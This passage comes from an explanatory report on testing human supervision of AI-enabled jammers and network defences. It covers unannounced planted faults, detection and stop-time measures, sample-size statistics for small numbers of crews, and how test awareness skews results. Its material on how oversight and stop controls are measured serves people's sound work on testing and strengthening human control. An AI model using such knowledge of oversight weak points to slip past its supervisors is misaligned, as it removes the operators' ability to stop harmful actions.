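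Research sometimes assumes how quickly people can intervene instead of testing it. For example, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) uses a cyber-defence simulation to compare human review of every alert with automatic containment on 73 attack cases. Human review contained 32 of them, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes but contained only 17, partly because the AI dismissed some real attacks, and about two of its 16 actions a day hit innocent users or machines. The simulator drew each human review delay from a statistical distribution, so the comparison shows what would happen if analysts took that long but doesn't test whether they would.

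Helmer and colleagues also say that proper tests are hard because AI usually needs huge numbers of test runs, whereas most programmes could get "tens of test participants" at best. They would like to simulate the people as well, but say that nobody has a validated way to do this yet.

### Planting faults without warning

A workable test would deliberately make the system fail while ordinary operators are supervising it. For a jammer, it might go like this:

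1. Before the test, officials decide what counts as success. They might require nine crews in ten to stop a fault before it exceeds the damage limit from the previous section's formula.
2. Crews with normal training fly full-length simulated missions in a closed-loop laboratory, using the real displays and controls. They also have their usual other work to do.
3. At an unannounced moment, the testers' software makes the jammer treat a friendly radar as hostile. Other missions contain subtler faults, such as one wrong transmission in 20, or a jammer that ignores stop commands sent through its own software.
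4. Many missions contain no fault. Some include behaviour that looks strange but is correct, such as an unfamiliar countermeasure that works.
5. Afterwards, testers replay the mission with the crew to find out what they noticed and when.

A network defender could go through the same test on a cyber range, where testers plant false alerts that make it isolate healthy computers. In either case they would record four things:

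| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of planted faults that the crew notices | Whether the display shows the fault at all |
| Time to stop | From the first harmful action to the last | Slow recognition, hesitation or a slow control |
| Wrong stops | Stops per hour while the system is working properly | Crews that score well by distrusting everything |
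| Damage | Harm before the stop, plus harm from wrong stops | Whether supervision does more good than harm |

Testers should plant some faults late in a long shift. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* notes that naval crews searching for undersea threats may already be tired from running the survey vehicles when they start to examine the data. A jammer's crew may likewise have flown for hours before anything goes wrong.

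The same test can compare displays. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students followed or rejected software's advice on which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. They made that choice more accurately when the display showed more of the software's reasoning, but adding a number for its confidence did not help. Tests with planted faults could show whether this holds for crews who have only seconds to look.

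### What can 20 crews show?

Suppose 20 crews each face one planted fault, and 16 of them stop it in time. The observed success rate p is 80%. With n crews, the usual approximate margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 20 crews, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 17.5 percentage points. This approximation is rough for such a small group; an exact calculation puts the success rate between 56% and 94%. The true failure rate could be from about one crew in 16 to nearly one in two. Even if all 20 crews succeeded, the failure rate could still be up to about 14%, by the zero-failure formula used earlier.

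Reducing the margin of error to 10 percentage points takes about 62 crews, and reducing it to 5 takes about 246. Few programmes could find that many. Getting enough results is especially hard with cyber teams because a whole team may produce only one. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes five exercises with ten defenders in each. If the ten work together on the same fault, 50 people provide only five results.

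Testers could give each crew several faults, but results from the same crew tend to be similar. In the air-traffic experiment, about 63% of the variation in whether people caught a failure was within individuals and 37% was between them. If crews varied in the same way, giving 20 crews six faults each would produce 120 results, which together would be about as informative as 42 independent ones (120 / (1 + 5 × 0.37)). The margin of error would shrink from 17.5 percentage points to about 12. However, a crew that has just met one planted fault will be looking for the next, so testers should report each crew's first result separately.

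Stopping times need similar caution. If the slowest of 20 crews takes nine seconds to stop the system, there is still about a 5% chance (1 in 21) that the next comparable crew will take longer. An average would also be misleading if it left out crews that never stopped the system.

Testers can ease the mismatch by using crews only to measure reaction times. They can run thousands of tests without a crew to measure how quickly the stop control works and how much damage each kind of fault does per second, then combine those results with the 20 crews' reaction times to estimate total damage. This gives a much better estimate of the machine's behavior, but the reaction times still come from only 20 crews, and the method assumes that a crew would react to an untested fault much as it did to a tested one.

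### Crews who know they are being tested

Crews in a test expect trouble, so they may watch the jammer more closely than they would after dozens of uneventful patrols. The test would then overstate how reliably they intervene. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, because crews who miss a fault when they are rested and suspicious will probably miss it in service too.

Being tested can also have the opposite effect, making crews more willing to intervene than they would be in combat. A crew that believes a missile is coming may hesitate to switch off a jammer, which is safe to do in a laboratory. Testers can reduce this difference by scoring the crew on whether its aircraft survives, but they can't reproduce the fear.

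The best remedy is to make planted faults rare and part of ordinary training. A squadron could tell its crews that faults may appear in any simulator session during the year, then plant one in perhaps one session in ten. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A year of such sessions would also provide more results than a single formal test. The faults would have to stay in simulators or on isolated networks, because a crew that suspected a drill might dismiss a real fault or shut down a working jammer it needed.
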